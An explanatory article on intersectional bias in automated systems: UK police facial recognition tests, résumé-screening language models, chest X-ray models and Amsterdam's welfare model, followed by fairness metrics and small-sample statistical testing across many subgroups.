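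The comparison between women and men is also misleading. Weighted by the number of volunteers, the rate was about 1.2% for Asian and white women together, slightly below the 1.4% for Asian, Black and white men. Black women therefore account for the whole gap between women and men. The subheading of Wilding and Boffey's article *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the system as more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and for Black people. That is correct for both averages, but at this threshold it is wrong about white women and Black men.

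Among Asian volunteers, men had a higher rate than women, but the difference was not statistically significant and, with 45 men and 53 women, could easily be chance. There is no good evidence here that Asian women face an added disadvantage, so "non-white women" would be a poor description of the group at risk.

The article also reports that the system produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. The ratio is accurate, but one more false match for a white woman would have halved it. The laboratory ran about ten searches per volunteer, so the 0.1% rate for 82 white women amounts to roughly one false match. The rate for Black women is also less precise than it looks, because the searches came from only 60 people. Its standard error of 2.6 points implies a plausible range of about 5% to 15%, though even the bottom of that range is far above the rates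 for white women and Black men.

Similar caution applies to a larger ratio in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The article cites a finding that the best system in March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for women from West Africa over 65 as for men from Eastern Europe aged 35 to 50. Comparing the worst and best of many small groups will produce a dramatic ratio, especially if the best group has almost no errors.

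The false positive rate in the British test also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory reported age separately from race and sex, so its figures don't show whether the rate was even higher for young Black women.

### How the threshold changes the result

The laboratory repeated its calculations at five thresholds. The table's second column shows the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the other columns show false positive rates.

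| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

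Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 helps the system find the right person in fewer than one additional search per hundred, but it makes a false match for a Black woman about seven times as likely. At 0.7, a warning about race would apply to Black men too, because their false positive rate is higher than that of white people of either sex. The ratio of Black women's false positive rate to Black men's falls from about 25 to 2.7, so a tester who reported only the ratio would conclude that the disparity had shrunk, even though the gap grows from 9.5 to 44.8 percentage points.

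At 0.9, the software made no false matches, but a different subgroup, Black men, fared worst. It found only 83.0% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 90.1% of Black women and 99.0% of Asian men. The difference between Black men and Black women narrowly missed statistical significance. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but it doesn't help the victim of the crime. The police also use the system to identify missing and dead people, and a missed match doesn't help them or their families.

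Which subgroup the software disadvantages therefore depends on the threshold. The Home Office says that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches become common for some groups.

### Who bears a false match

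A false match harms the stranger whose custody photograph appears on the list. The person in the submitted picture is usually unharmed, since the police still don't know who that person is. How often members of a group are harmed this way depends on the software's errors and on how often the police search for people who look like them.

The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales in order to examine both effects. The table shows the result for searches where the right person was not in the database, at a threshold of 0.7.

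| | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Black women's share of the false matches is nine times their share of the arrests. But the database had about the same number of photographs from each subgroup, so the last column also indicates the relative risk per photograph. By that measure, a photograph of a white man or an Asian man is about three times as likely as one of a Black woman to appear as a false match. The risk is higher for white men because the police search for them so often, and for Asian men because fairly frequent searches combine with a high error rate.

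At 0.8 the software's errors matter more. If the police ran 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database, in the same proportions as arrests, the false positive rates imply that about 38 searches would produce a false match for Asian men, 10 for Black women, 3 for Black men and almost none for white men. Black women would have the highest rate per search, but Asian men would account for most of the false matches. The figure for Asian men is uncertain because it rests on 45 volunteers, but it is still a reason not to judge the software's errors by the 9.9% alone.

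The database police actually search is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, and its mix of people is probably closer to the arrest figures than to six equal groups. A search for a white man would then compare him with many more white men who might resemble him, which could raise his false positive rate. The volunteers' photographs were also sharp and mostly well posed, unlike much security footage. The pattern at a given threshold may therefore differ in police use, and only a test on operational images could show by how much.

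### What the police did about the threshold

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

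The forces had good reason to worry about losing useful leads, but that fall doesn't show how many they lost. If police photographs were as good as the volunteers', even a threshold of 0.9 would have kept more than 90% of the correct matches, and most of the possible matches that disappeared would have been false. If the police were mainly using blurred footage, many correct matches may have scored below the new threshold. To find out, the police would have needed to check a sample of the lost matches against the outcome of each investigation.

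The public learned of the findings in December 2025. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Jones said in March 2026 that one chief constable sets it for every force, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't tell which column of false positive rates applies, or whether Black men are among those at higher risk.

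The Home Office's main defence was human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each examine a possible match, and the police must find other evidence before acting on it. This review could prevent much of the harm, and the laboratory did not test it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

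His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, examined the safeguards in 2026 and found them weaker than the Home Office had suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the inspection, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. Some checked too little before acting, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also submitted blurred pictures, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still be falsely matched.

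CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 14% under the stricter threshold, though it includes correct matches and the mix of photographs may have changed. Both summaries say the inspectorate also warned that the software more often wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities. An officer who took that warning literally might be equally wary of matches for Black men and Black women, although the test gives most reason for caution with Black women. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised legislation and a new oversight body.

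### A second algorithm on the same photographs

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and almost the same database, so the two products are unusually easy to compare.

Idemia's scores use a different scale. When the right person was in the database, the correct picture always scored at least 3,981. When the person was absent, no stranger scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the system finds everyone who is in the database and produces no false matches, so no subgroup by race and sex is at a disadvantage.

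Differences appear outside that range. The National Physical Laboratory chose a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches. At that threshold, the rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men, 3.2% for white women and 3.8% for white men. The variation among the six subgroups was not statistically significant. The laboratory accepts this as one way of being equitable, but a small test makes that standard easier to meet. The pattern is similar enough to Cognitec's to justify a larger test.

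At a very high threshold, Idemia missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. Cognitec missed more Black men than Black women at its highest threshold. Since the photographs were the same, these results must depend on how each algorithm compares faces, not only on how Black women's and Black men's faces look in pictures.

The two products can be compared more directly at thresholds where their overall false positive rates are similar, 2.7% for Cognitec and 2.0% for Idemia.

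| | Cognitec | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly, and its software still found everyone who was in the database. Replacing the software therefore looks like a better fix than adjusting Cognitec's threshold, which can reduce false matches only by missing more true ones.

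As the Home Office says, Idemia's algorithm can run without significant differences between groups, but this has been shown only on these photographs. A database a hundred times as large would give each face many more chances to resemble a stranger's, which would raise the highest scores for false matches, and poor footage would lower the scores for correct matches. If the two ranges of scores overlapped, the police would again have to choose between more false matches and more missed ones, and the differences between subgroups could return. As of March 2026, the police had not yet tested the new system in operation.

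Police may also use facial recognition to identify someone in the street, with an officer photographing the person and searching for the face immediately. A false match then affects the person in front of the officer, so the choice of whom to photograph matters as much as the software. Bot Mutiny mentions figures from South Wales, where people from ethnic minorities were 24% of those selected for such checks in 2025 but about 7% of the population. An algorithm with equal error rates for every subgroup would still produce more false matches per resident among minorities there.

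### Language models that screen résumés

Unlike tests of face recognition, tests of hiring software often have no correct answer to compare against, because nobody knows which applicant would have done the job better. Researchers instead give a language model the same résumé under different names, as audit studies do with human employers.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan published a large experiment of this kind in 2024. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The models ranked more than 500 résumés by their similarity to job descriptions in nine occupations. They significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, and the models never preferred them to white men in the direct comparison.

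The models preferred Black women's names to Black men's in 67% of the tests and did the reverse in 15%. The separate averages for race and gender would have led an employer to worry most about Black women, because the models preferred men's names overall. As with Cognitec, the separate tests detected a problem but pointed to the wrong subgroup.

Jiafu An and colleagues got a different result in 2025. They asked five conversational models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and many gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

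A test on race can almost completely miss a disadvantage that follows that pattern. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white men, 52% of white women, 52% of Black women and 48% of Black men, with equal numbers in each subgroup. The averages are 51% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants, because Black women's higher rate offsets Black men's lower one. The sex test finds a gap of three points in favour of women but does not show that race matters among men. All these gaps are small, and every impact ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but in a competition with thousands of applicants, many people could still miss out on an interview because of them.

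In a third experiment, also from 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several commercial and open models and found preferences for Black applicants over white ones and for women over men. They made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture, and instructions to be selective. These details produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, even where a simple instruction to avoid discrimination had previously seemed to work.

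The three results do not contradict one another, because the experiments measured different behaviour. An embedding model compares texts and has usually had no training in how to treat job applicants fairly. A conversational model writes an answer, and its developer may have trained it to avoid prejudice, perhaps so strongly that it overcorrects. Scores out of 100 also differ from yes-or-no answers, because a small difference in scores can change the decision only near the cutoff. Wilson and Caliskan found that even the length of the résumé and the commonness of the name affected the rankings.

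The choice of names matters too. Two experiments on the same model may get different results if the Black men's names in one suggest a lower social class than those in the other. An employer therefore can't assume that a published result applies to its own system. It would need to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and typical résumés, and repeat the test when the developer replaces the model. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the experiments are now useful mainly for their methods.

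### Chest X-rays

In medicine, unlike hiring, researchers can compare a model's output with a diagnosis. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of models that detect disease in chest X-rays, using five image collections from different countries. The models had learned from X-rays paired with text instead of from separate labels for each disease. Yang and colleagues focused on underdiagnosis, in which a model misses a disease that the patient has.

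Compared with qualified radiologists, the models more often underdiagnosed patients from marginalised groups, and the rates were higher still in some combined subgroups, such as Black women. This resembles Microsoft's result in *Gender Shades* more than Cognitec's. The averages for race and for sex each identified the disadvantaged group, but they understated the risk for people with both disadvantages. A hospital that tested each attribute separately would have seen a problem but might have thought it small enough to tolerate. The higher rate for Black women doesn't by itself establish an interaction, because separate effects of race and sex could add up to the same result.

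### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check project suggests that correcting a model for one attribute can be unreliable outside the laboratory. The city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published a joint account of the project in 2025. The developers left out sensitive attributes such as nationality and sex, but an early version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others.

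The developers reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced the gap in their tests. In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. It also performed no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned the project.

The correction did not necessarily cause the new gaps. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the people in the older records, and a model's errors can change when the population does. Even so, the correction did not do what the city needed, because balance in the old data did not carry over to new applicants.

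The separate results for nationality and sex also don't show which groups the errors affected. Dutch women could account for both gaps, just as Black women accounted for the gap between women and men in the Cognitec test. If so, a second correction favouring all women and all Dutch nationals would also benefit migrant women and Dutch men, who might not have been at any disadvantage.

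## Tests that cover many subgroups, and what small samples can show

To learn whether Dutch women accounted for both gaps in its pilot, Amsterdam would have needed four error rates, one for each combination of nationality and sex. With six or eight attributes, there can be thousands of combinations, many with only a few people in them. Researchers have proposed several ways to judge from so many error rates whether a system is biased.

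Two of the earlier lenders help compare these methods. Each had 1,000 applicants: 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 non-white men and 100 non-white women. The "parity lender" approved 45%, 55%, 70% and 30% of these subgroups, respectively, which gave it exact parity on race and on sex. The "32% lender" approved 32% of non-white women and 50% of everyone else.

### Comparing the best- and worst-treated subgroups

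The simplest method is to calculate a rate for every subgroup and divide the lowest by the highest. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, call the result the min-max ratio. For selection rates, it is the impact ratio of the worst-treated subgroup, which is 30 / 70 = 0.43 for the parity lender and 32 / 50 = 0.64 for the 32% lender. The method also works for other rates, such as true positive rates, which range from 0.5 to 0.944 across subgroups in an example from the paper, giving a ratio of 0.53.

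A ratio of at least 0.8 means that every subgroup on the tester's list, however small, has at least 80% of the rate of any other. But in a sample, the highest and lowest rates depend partly on chance. Suppose a lender treats 100 subgroups of 20 people identically and approves half of all applicants. The highest subgroup rate will probably be 75% or 80% and the lowest 20% or 25%, so the ratio will be about 0.3.

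James Foulds and colleagues proposed a stricter version called differential fairness, which covers refusals as well as approvals:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | subgroup i) / P(D = d | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε, for every pair of subgroups and for d = 1 and d = 0

An ε of 0 means all the rates are equal, and a ratio of four-fifths corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The 32% lender has an ε of ln(50 / 32) = 0.45. The earlier lender that approved 90% of one group and 75% of another passes the four-fifths rule, but its ε is ln(25 / 10) = 0.92 because it refused 10% of the first group and 25% of the second.

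If a subgroup has one member and the lender refuses her, the subgroup's approval rate is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues therefore use a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a small number, α, of imaginary approvals and the same number of imaginary refusals to every subgroup. Němeček and colleagues point out that with many attributes, the choice of α determines the result. Suppose one subgroup has a single member, who was approved, and another has a single member, who was refused. With α = 1, their estimated approval rates are 67% and 33%, and ε is 0.69. With α = 0.1, the same decisions give rates of 92% and 8%, and ε is 2.4.

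### Weighting a gap by the size of the subgroup

Kearns and colleagues, who named fairness gerrymandering, multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A system passes with tolerance γ if, for every subgroup g in a chosen collection,

P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

A version for errors compares false positive rates instead of approval rates, and weights the gap by the share of people who belong to g and don't have the outcome. Non-white women are 10% of the 32% lender's applicants, and their approval rate is 16.2 points below the overall rate of 48.2%. Their size-weighted gap is therefore 0.016, which means they get about 16 fewer approvals per 1,000 total applicants than they would at the overall rate. At the parity lender, all four subgroups have a gap of 0.020, because each gets 20 more or 20 fewer approvals per 1,000 total applicants than it would at the overall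 rate.

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use mutual information, which measures how much a person's subgroup reveals about the decision:

I = Σ P(g, d) × ln[ P(g, d) / (P(g) × P(d)) ]

The sum runs over every subgroup g and every decision d. It is zero only if the decision is independent of the subgroup, so perfect parity on race and sex separately is not enough. The measure also works for outcomes with more than two values. Monnier and colleagues used it to train a model that classifies hair colour in photographs. They report that it reduced bias while keeping the predictions accurate, but warn that values for different fairness criteria are not directly comparable.

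The last row of the table below changes the 32% lender's applicants so that only 25 are non-white women, of whom it approves 8.

| | Min-max ratio | ε | Largest size-weighted gap | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity lender | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 32% lender | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 32% lender with 25 non-white women | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The ratio and ε reflect how badly the lender treats an applicant in the worst-off subgroup, so they stay the same when the subgroup shrinks. The two size-weighted measures fall by about 70% because they reflect the total amount of unequal treatment.

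### Why the search for an unfair subgroup is hard

A tester can calculate every rate for four subgroups, but dozens of attributes produce far too many subgroups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues define subgroups by rules about protected attributes. One kind of rule requires several attributes at once, such as "Black, female and over 40". Another gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. The test cannot cover every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier would then count as unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

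They prove that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially the same problem as predicting the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose someone guesses that the parity lender refuses all non-white women and approves everyone else. The guess is right for 70 of the 100 non-white women and 470 of the 900 others, or 54% of all applicants, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is more accurate than a coin toss only because the lender treats non-white women differently. Conversely, any rule based on race and sex that predicts this lender's decisions better than a coin toss identifies a subgroup with an unusual approval rate.

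Computer scientists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning. If some rule in the collection beats a coin toss by a given margin, the learner has to find a rule that beats it by a somewhat smaller margin. The problem is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the collection is accurate, and "weak" because a small advantage is enough. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve it in a reasonable time on every dataset, even when the rules are simple conjunctions. Auditing for subgroup fairness is therefore just as hard in the worst case.

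This result concerns the hardest datasets, but ordinary learning programs often do well on real data. An auditor can use such a program to search for subgroups that are treated unfairly, though finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

Němeček and colleagues search with mixed-integer optimization, a general method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. This method can prove that a subgroup is the worst one, although the proof may take exponentially long. They also show that the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap is the one whose share of all approved applicants differs most from its share of all refused applicants. At the 32% lender, non-white women are 6.6% of approved applicants and 13.1% of refused applicants.

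### Training a model against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also designed an algorithm that trains a classifier to be fair to every subgroup in the collection. It sets up a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor, which repeat these steps:

1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and fairness penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap, taking into account all the classifiers chosen so far.
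3. If that gap exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for it.

The final system picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision. If both programs always found the best answers to their problems, this system would have nearly the lowest error rate possible for the chosen γ, and no subgroup's gap would exceed γ by much, but real programs can't always do so. The experiments also used a simpler version of the game, whose theoretical guarantee holds only after infinitely many rounds.

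The algorithm nevertheless worked on records of 1,994 American communities, where the task was to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The researchers used 122 features and treated 18 of them as protected because they concerned race or related matters. A model that predicted low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained models ranged from a 12% error rate with a largest gap of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no measured gap. Removing the measured gap therefore meant losing half of the improvement over the trivial model. This is not a good estimate of how much accuracy a lender would lose by making its model fair, because the subgroups were sets of communities, not people, and the researchers measured the results on the training data.

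Němeček and colleagues train models in a similar way. Their solver adds a fairness constraint only when it finds a subgroup that violates the tolerance, and often needs fewer than ten constraints.

### Calibration in every subgroup

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended calibration instead of parity. Kearns and colleagues describe their criterion, multicalibration, as approximate calibration within every subgroup in a rich collection. For a small tolerance α, it requires

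|P(Y = 1 | score = v, g) − v| ≤ α, for every score v and every subgroup g

Suppose a lender scores 200 applicants as 60% likely to repay, with 50 applicants from each combination of race and sex. If 25 of the white men, 35 of the white women, 35 of the non-white men and 25 of the non-white women would repay, the score is calibrated by race and by sex, because 60% of each race and 60% of each sex would repay. But the true rate is 50% for white men and non-white women and 70% for white women and non-white men, so the score is off by ten percentage points in every subgroup.

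Multicalibration guarantees that a score means roughly the same thing in every subgroup, so a woman who belongs to several subgroups gets a score that is consistent with all of them. It does not equalize selection or error rates, which generally differ when base rates do, but correcting the scores makes them more accurate. If the lender replaced 60% with 50% or 70% as appropriate, the average squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.23. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for multicalibration, but it requires a program that can solve the agnostic learning problem.

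A lender with only this sample could not be confident about the correction. If the true repayment rate were 60% in a subgroup of 50, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate of 50% or 70%.

### How much a small sample can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many samples, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For a proportion p measured on n people, it extends about this far on each side:

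margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system is correct for 90% of a sample of 60 people, the 95% margin of error is about 7.6 percentage points. With 1,000 people, it is about 1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Comparisons between groups are less certain because both rates have sampling error. Two groups of 60 with accuracies of about 90% would have to differ by nearly 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Tests of true positive rates use even less data because they include only the people who have the outcome.

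Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, so subgroups increase faster than most datasets grow. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with six attributes. Three have two values each, gender has three, ethnic background has nine, and nationality or locality has twelve. Together they produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, and including age would multiply that number again. Even without age, a dataset of 100,000 people would average only 39 per subgroup, and real populations are spread much less evenly.

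Some subgroups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination against them. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many refusals a subgroup needs before its disadvantage is statistically significant. If a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 refusals, and if the lender refuses half, the subgroup needs at least 9. If the lender refuses 90%, a subgroup with fewer than 35 members can't reach significance even when every member is refused, because chance could too easily explain the refusals.

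Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed tolerance of ten points on COMPAS and another standard dataset. They split each dataset into training and test data in 20 different ways. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed tolerance indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test found no significant gap in any. In a large subgroup of the other dataset, the fixed tolerance missed a gap that was too consistent to be chance, because the gap was less than ten points.

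*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this kind of test into a score called significant excess. The score is zero if the confidence interval for a gap includes zero; otherwise, it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The 32% lender approves non-white women 18 points less often than everyone else, with an interval of about 8 to 28 points, so the significant excess is 8 points. With only 25 non-white women, the interval would run from −1 to 37 and the score would be zero. If the lender's true approval rates were 32% and 50%, samples with 100 non-white women would show a significant gap about 95% of the time, but samples with 25 would do so only about half the time, so a score of zero for a small subgroup is weak evidence that there is no gap.

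### Testing thousands of subgroups

A tester who checks all 2,592 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect about 130 false alarms, even if the system treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but makes real gaps much harder to detect. In a subgroup of 60, an accuracy of 90% would have to differ from a known standard by about 16.5 points to be significant, compared with 7.6 without the correction.

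The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used in their study of hiring software, is less strict because it allows a small share of findings to be false. The best correction depends on how the findings will be used. A list of subgroups to investigate further can include some false alarms, but a public accusation of discrimination needs stronger evidence.

Overlapping subgroups such as Black women, Black people and women share members, so their results tend to be correlated. The Bonferroni correction is still valid for them but is stricter than necessary. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an alternative by John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, who repeatedly resample the data to calculate bounds that hold for many subgroups at once.

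### Borrowing information from other subgroups

An analyst can also estimate a small subgroup's rate partly from the results of other subgroups. One simple formula is

estimate = (approvals + k × r) / (n + k)

where n is the size of the subgroup, r is the average approval rate elsewhere, and k is the number of people's worth of evidence that the analyst gives to that average. Suppose r is 50% and k is 10. If the lender approved 2 of 10 people in a subgroup, the estimate is 35% instead of 20%. If it approved 200 of 1,000, the estimate is 20.3%, because a large subgroup provides enough evidence of its own. In a full Bayesian model, the analyst doesn't have to choose k by hand, because the model estimates it from how much the subgroups differ.

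Pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate on average and produces fewer extreme rates that are due only to chance. But it assumes that a small subgroup probably resembles the others. If the lender's true approval rate for the subgroup of 10 is 20%, the pooled estimate of 35% understates the subgroup's 30-point disadvantage by half.

A regression model borrows information in a more specific way, for example by adding an effect of race to an effect of sex. This works well if the two effects do add up. Fitted to the 32% lender's other three subgroups, such a model would predict a 50% approval rate for non-white women, because neither race nor sex alone changes the rate, and it would miss the disadvantage the tester is looking for. The analyst can add an interaction term and let the model pull it towards zero when data are scarce. This is a reasonable compromise, but the result for a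 very small subgroup will still depend mainly on the assumption that interactions are small.

Even a Bayesian analysis that doesn't pool subgroups makes an assumption. For small subgroups, Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, which they acknowledge is a modelling choice. It in effect adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, so the estimate for a subgroup with 2 approvals out of 10 rises from 20% to 25% (3 out of 12). A tester should therefore report the raw counts beside any adjusted estimate.

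### Whether small subgroups get a lower standard

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for a measure of intersectional fairness:

- Minimal justice: the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, particularly those with a history of discrimination.
- Consistent conceptualization: the measure must apply one idea of fairness, such as equality, to everyone without exceptions.
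- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not discourage people from collecting data or reward predictions that they know to be wrong.

Some well-known measures fail these requirements. Molina and Loiseau's bound allows severe discrimination if it affects few people, so Himmelreich and colleagues consider the bound inconsistent. Statistical parity can favor predictions known to be wrong, because even perfect predictions can violate it.

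They mainly criticize size weighting. Under the formula of Kearns and colleagues, a subgroup ten times smaller can have a gap ten times larger and still pass. If the tolerance is 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because the size-weighted gap would stay below 0.01 even if the system were wrong about every one of its members and right about everyone else.

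Size weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a system is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data. The size-weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the subgroup makes up 20%, the gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (Version 2 of the paper misprints this as 0.014.) The extra data would also lower overall accuracy to about 72%, which reduces the gap to 0.11, but the system would look about 16 times worse without having changed how it treats anyone. When Himmelreich and colleagues simulated this on real datasets, the gap usually grew as they added more members of a small subgroup. A tester can avoid the problem by using the subgroup's share of the real population instead of its share of the data, but this doesn't answer the objection about minimal justice.

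Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a very small subgroup. Weighted gaps are much easier to estimate, because a large error in a tiny subgroup's rate barely changes its weighted gap. With d yes-or-no attributes, the amount of data needed to estimate all the weighted gaps at once grows in proportion to d, even though the number of subgroups doubles with each added attribute.

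The uncertainty of small samples is a good reason not to condemn a system because of three applicants, but it doesn't justify weighting a gap by the subgroup's share of the population. Uncertainty depends mainly on how many people the tester has data on. One per cent of 1,000 applicants is 10 people, while one per cent of 10 million benefit claimants is 100,000, enough to measure their error rate very precisely. Weighting by population share treats both subgroups the same. No single cutoff for the size-weighted gap separated the statistically significant disparities from the others in either dataset that Ferrara and colleagues examined. A confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty directly, without lowering the standard for a small group that the tester can measure well.

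### Who has to prove what

A confidence interval doesn't settle what to conclude when it includes both acceptable and unacceptable values. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two presumptions. They also replace equality with a minimum standard, under which every subgroup should receive at least some level of accuracy c. If m is the system's measured accuracy for a subgroup of n people, the "optimist" presumes the system fair and fails it only if, for some subgroup,

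m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n) < c

The "pessimist" presumes it unfair and passes it only if, for every subgroup,

m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n) > c

The table applies both tests to one subgroup at a time, with a minimum standard of 85%.

| Measured accuracy | People | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 84% to 96% | Pass | Fail |
| 90% | 1,000 | 88% to 92% | Pass | Pass |
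| 80% | 60 | 72% to 88% | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | 1,000 | 78% to 82% | Fail | Fail |

The two presumptions lead to the same verdict with 1,000 people, but with 60 the verdict depends entirely on which presumption is used, even when the measured accuracy is five points too low.

The optimist's test could encourage a developer to avoid collecting data that might reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 datasets and found that adding data generally improved the system's result on both tests, because the models became more accurate. But they measured accuracy partly on records they had also used for training, which would make added data look more helpful than it was. The experiment also doesn't apply to an outside auditor, whose extra data would not improve the model.

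The pessimist's test has the opposite problem, since a good system can fail because a subgroup is small. Even if the system makes no errors on a subgroup, the subgroup needs at least 19 members before a tester can be 95% confident that the system's accuracy on it exceeds 85%. A system tested on 2,592 subgroups would almost certainly fail. The formula above does not show this problem, because its margin is zero when the measured accuracy is 100%, so a subgroup of one person would pass. Testers need an exact method for such cases.

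When a tester presumes the system is fair, correcting for multiple testing makes unfairness harder to prove with each subgroup added, which protects the developer. A tester who presumes the system is unfair needs no correction, because a subgroup that is truly below the standard has at most about a 5% chance of passing, however many others the tester checks.

In its test of British police face search software, the National Physical Laboratory counted a difference as equitable if it was not statistically significant. At the highest threshold, the software found 90.1% of the Black women in the database and 83.0% of the Black men. The p-value was 0.051, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 5.1% of the time. Since the cutoff was 5%, this difference counts as equitable.

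The gap was 7.1 points, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 14, so the results are about as compatible with a gap of 14 points as with no gap. With the same rates and twice as many volunteers, the p-value would have been about 0.005, and the laboratory would not have counted the difference as equitable. The laboratory made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so an isolated p-value just below 0.05 would not have been strong evidence of unfairness either.

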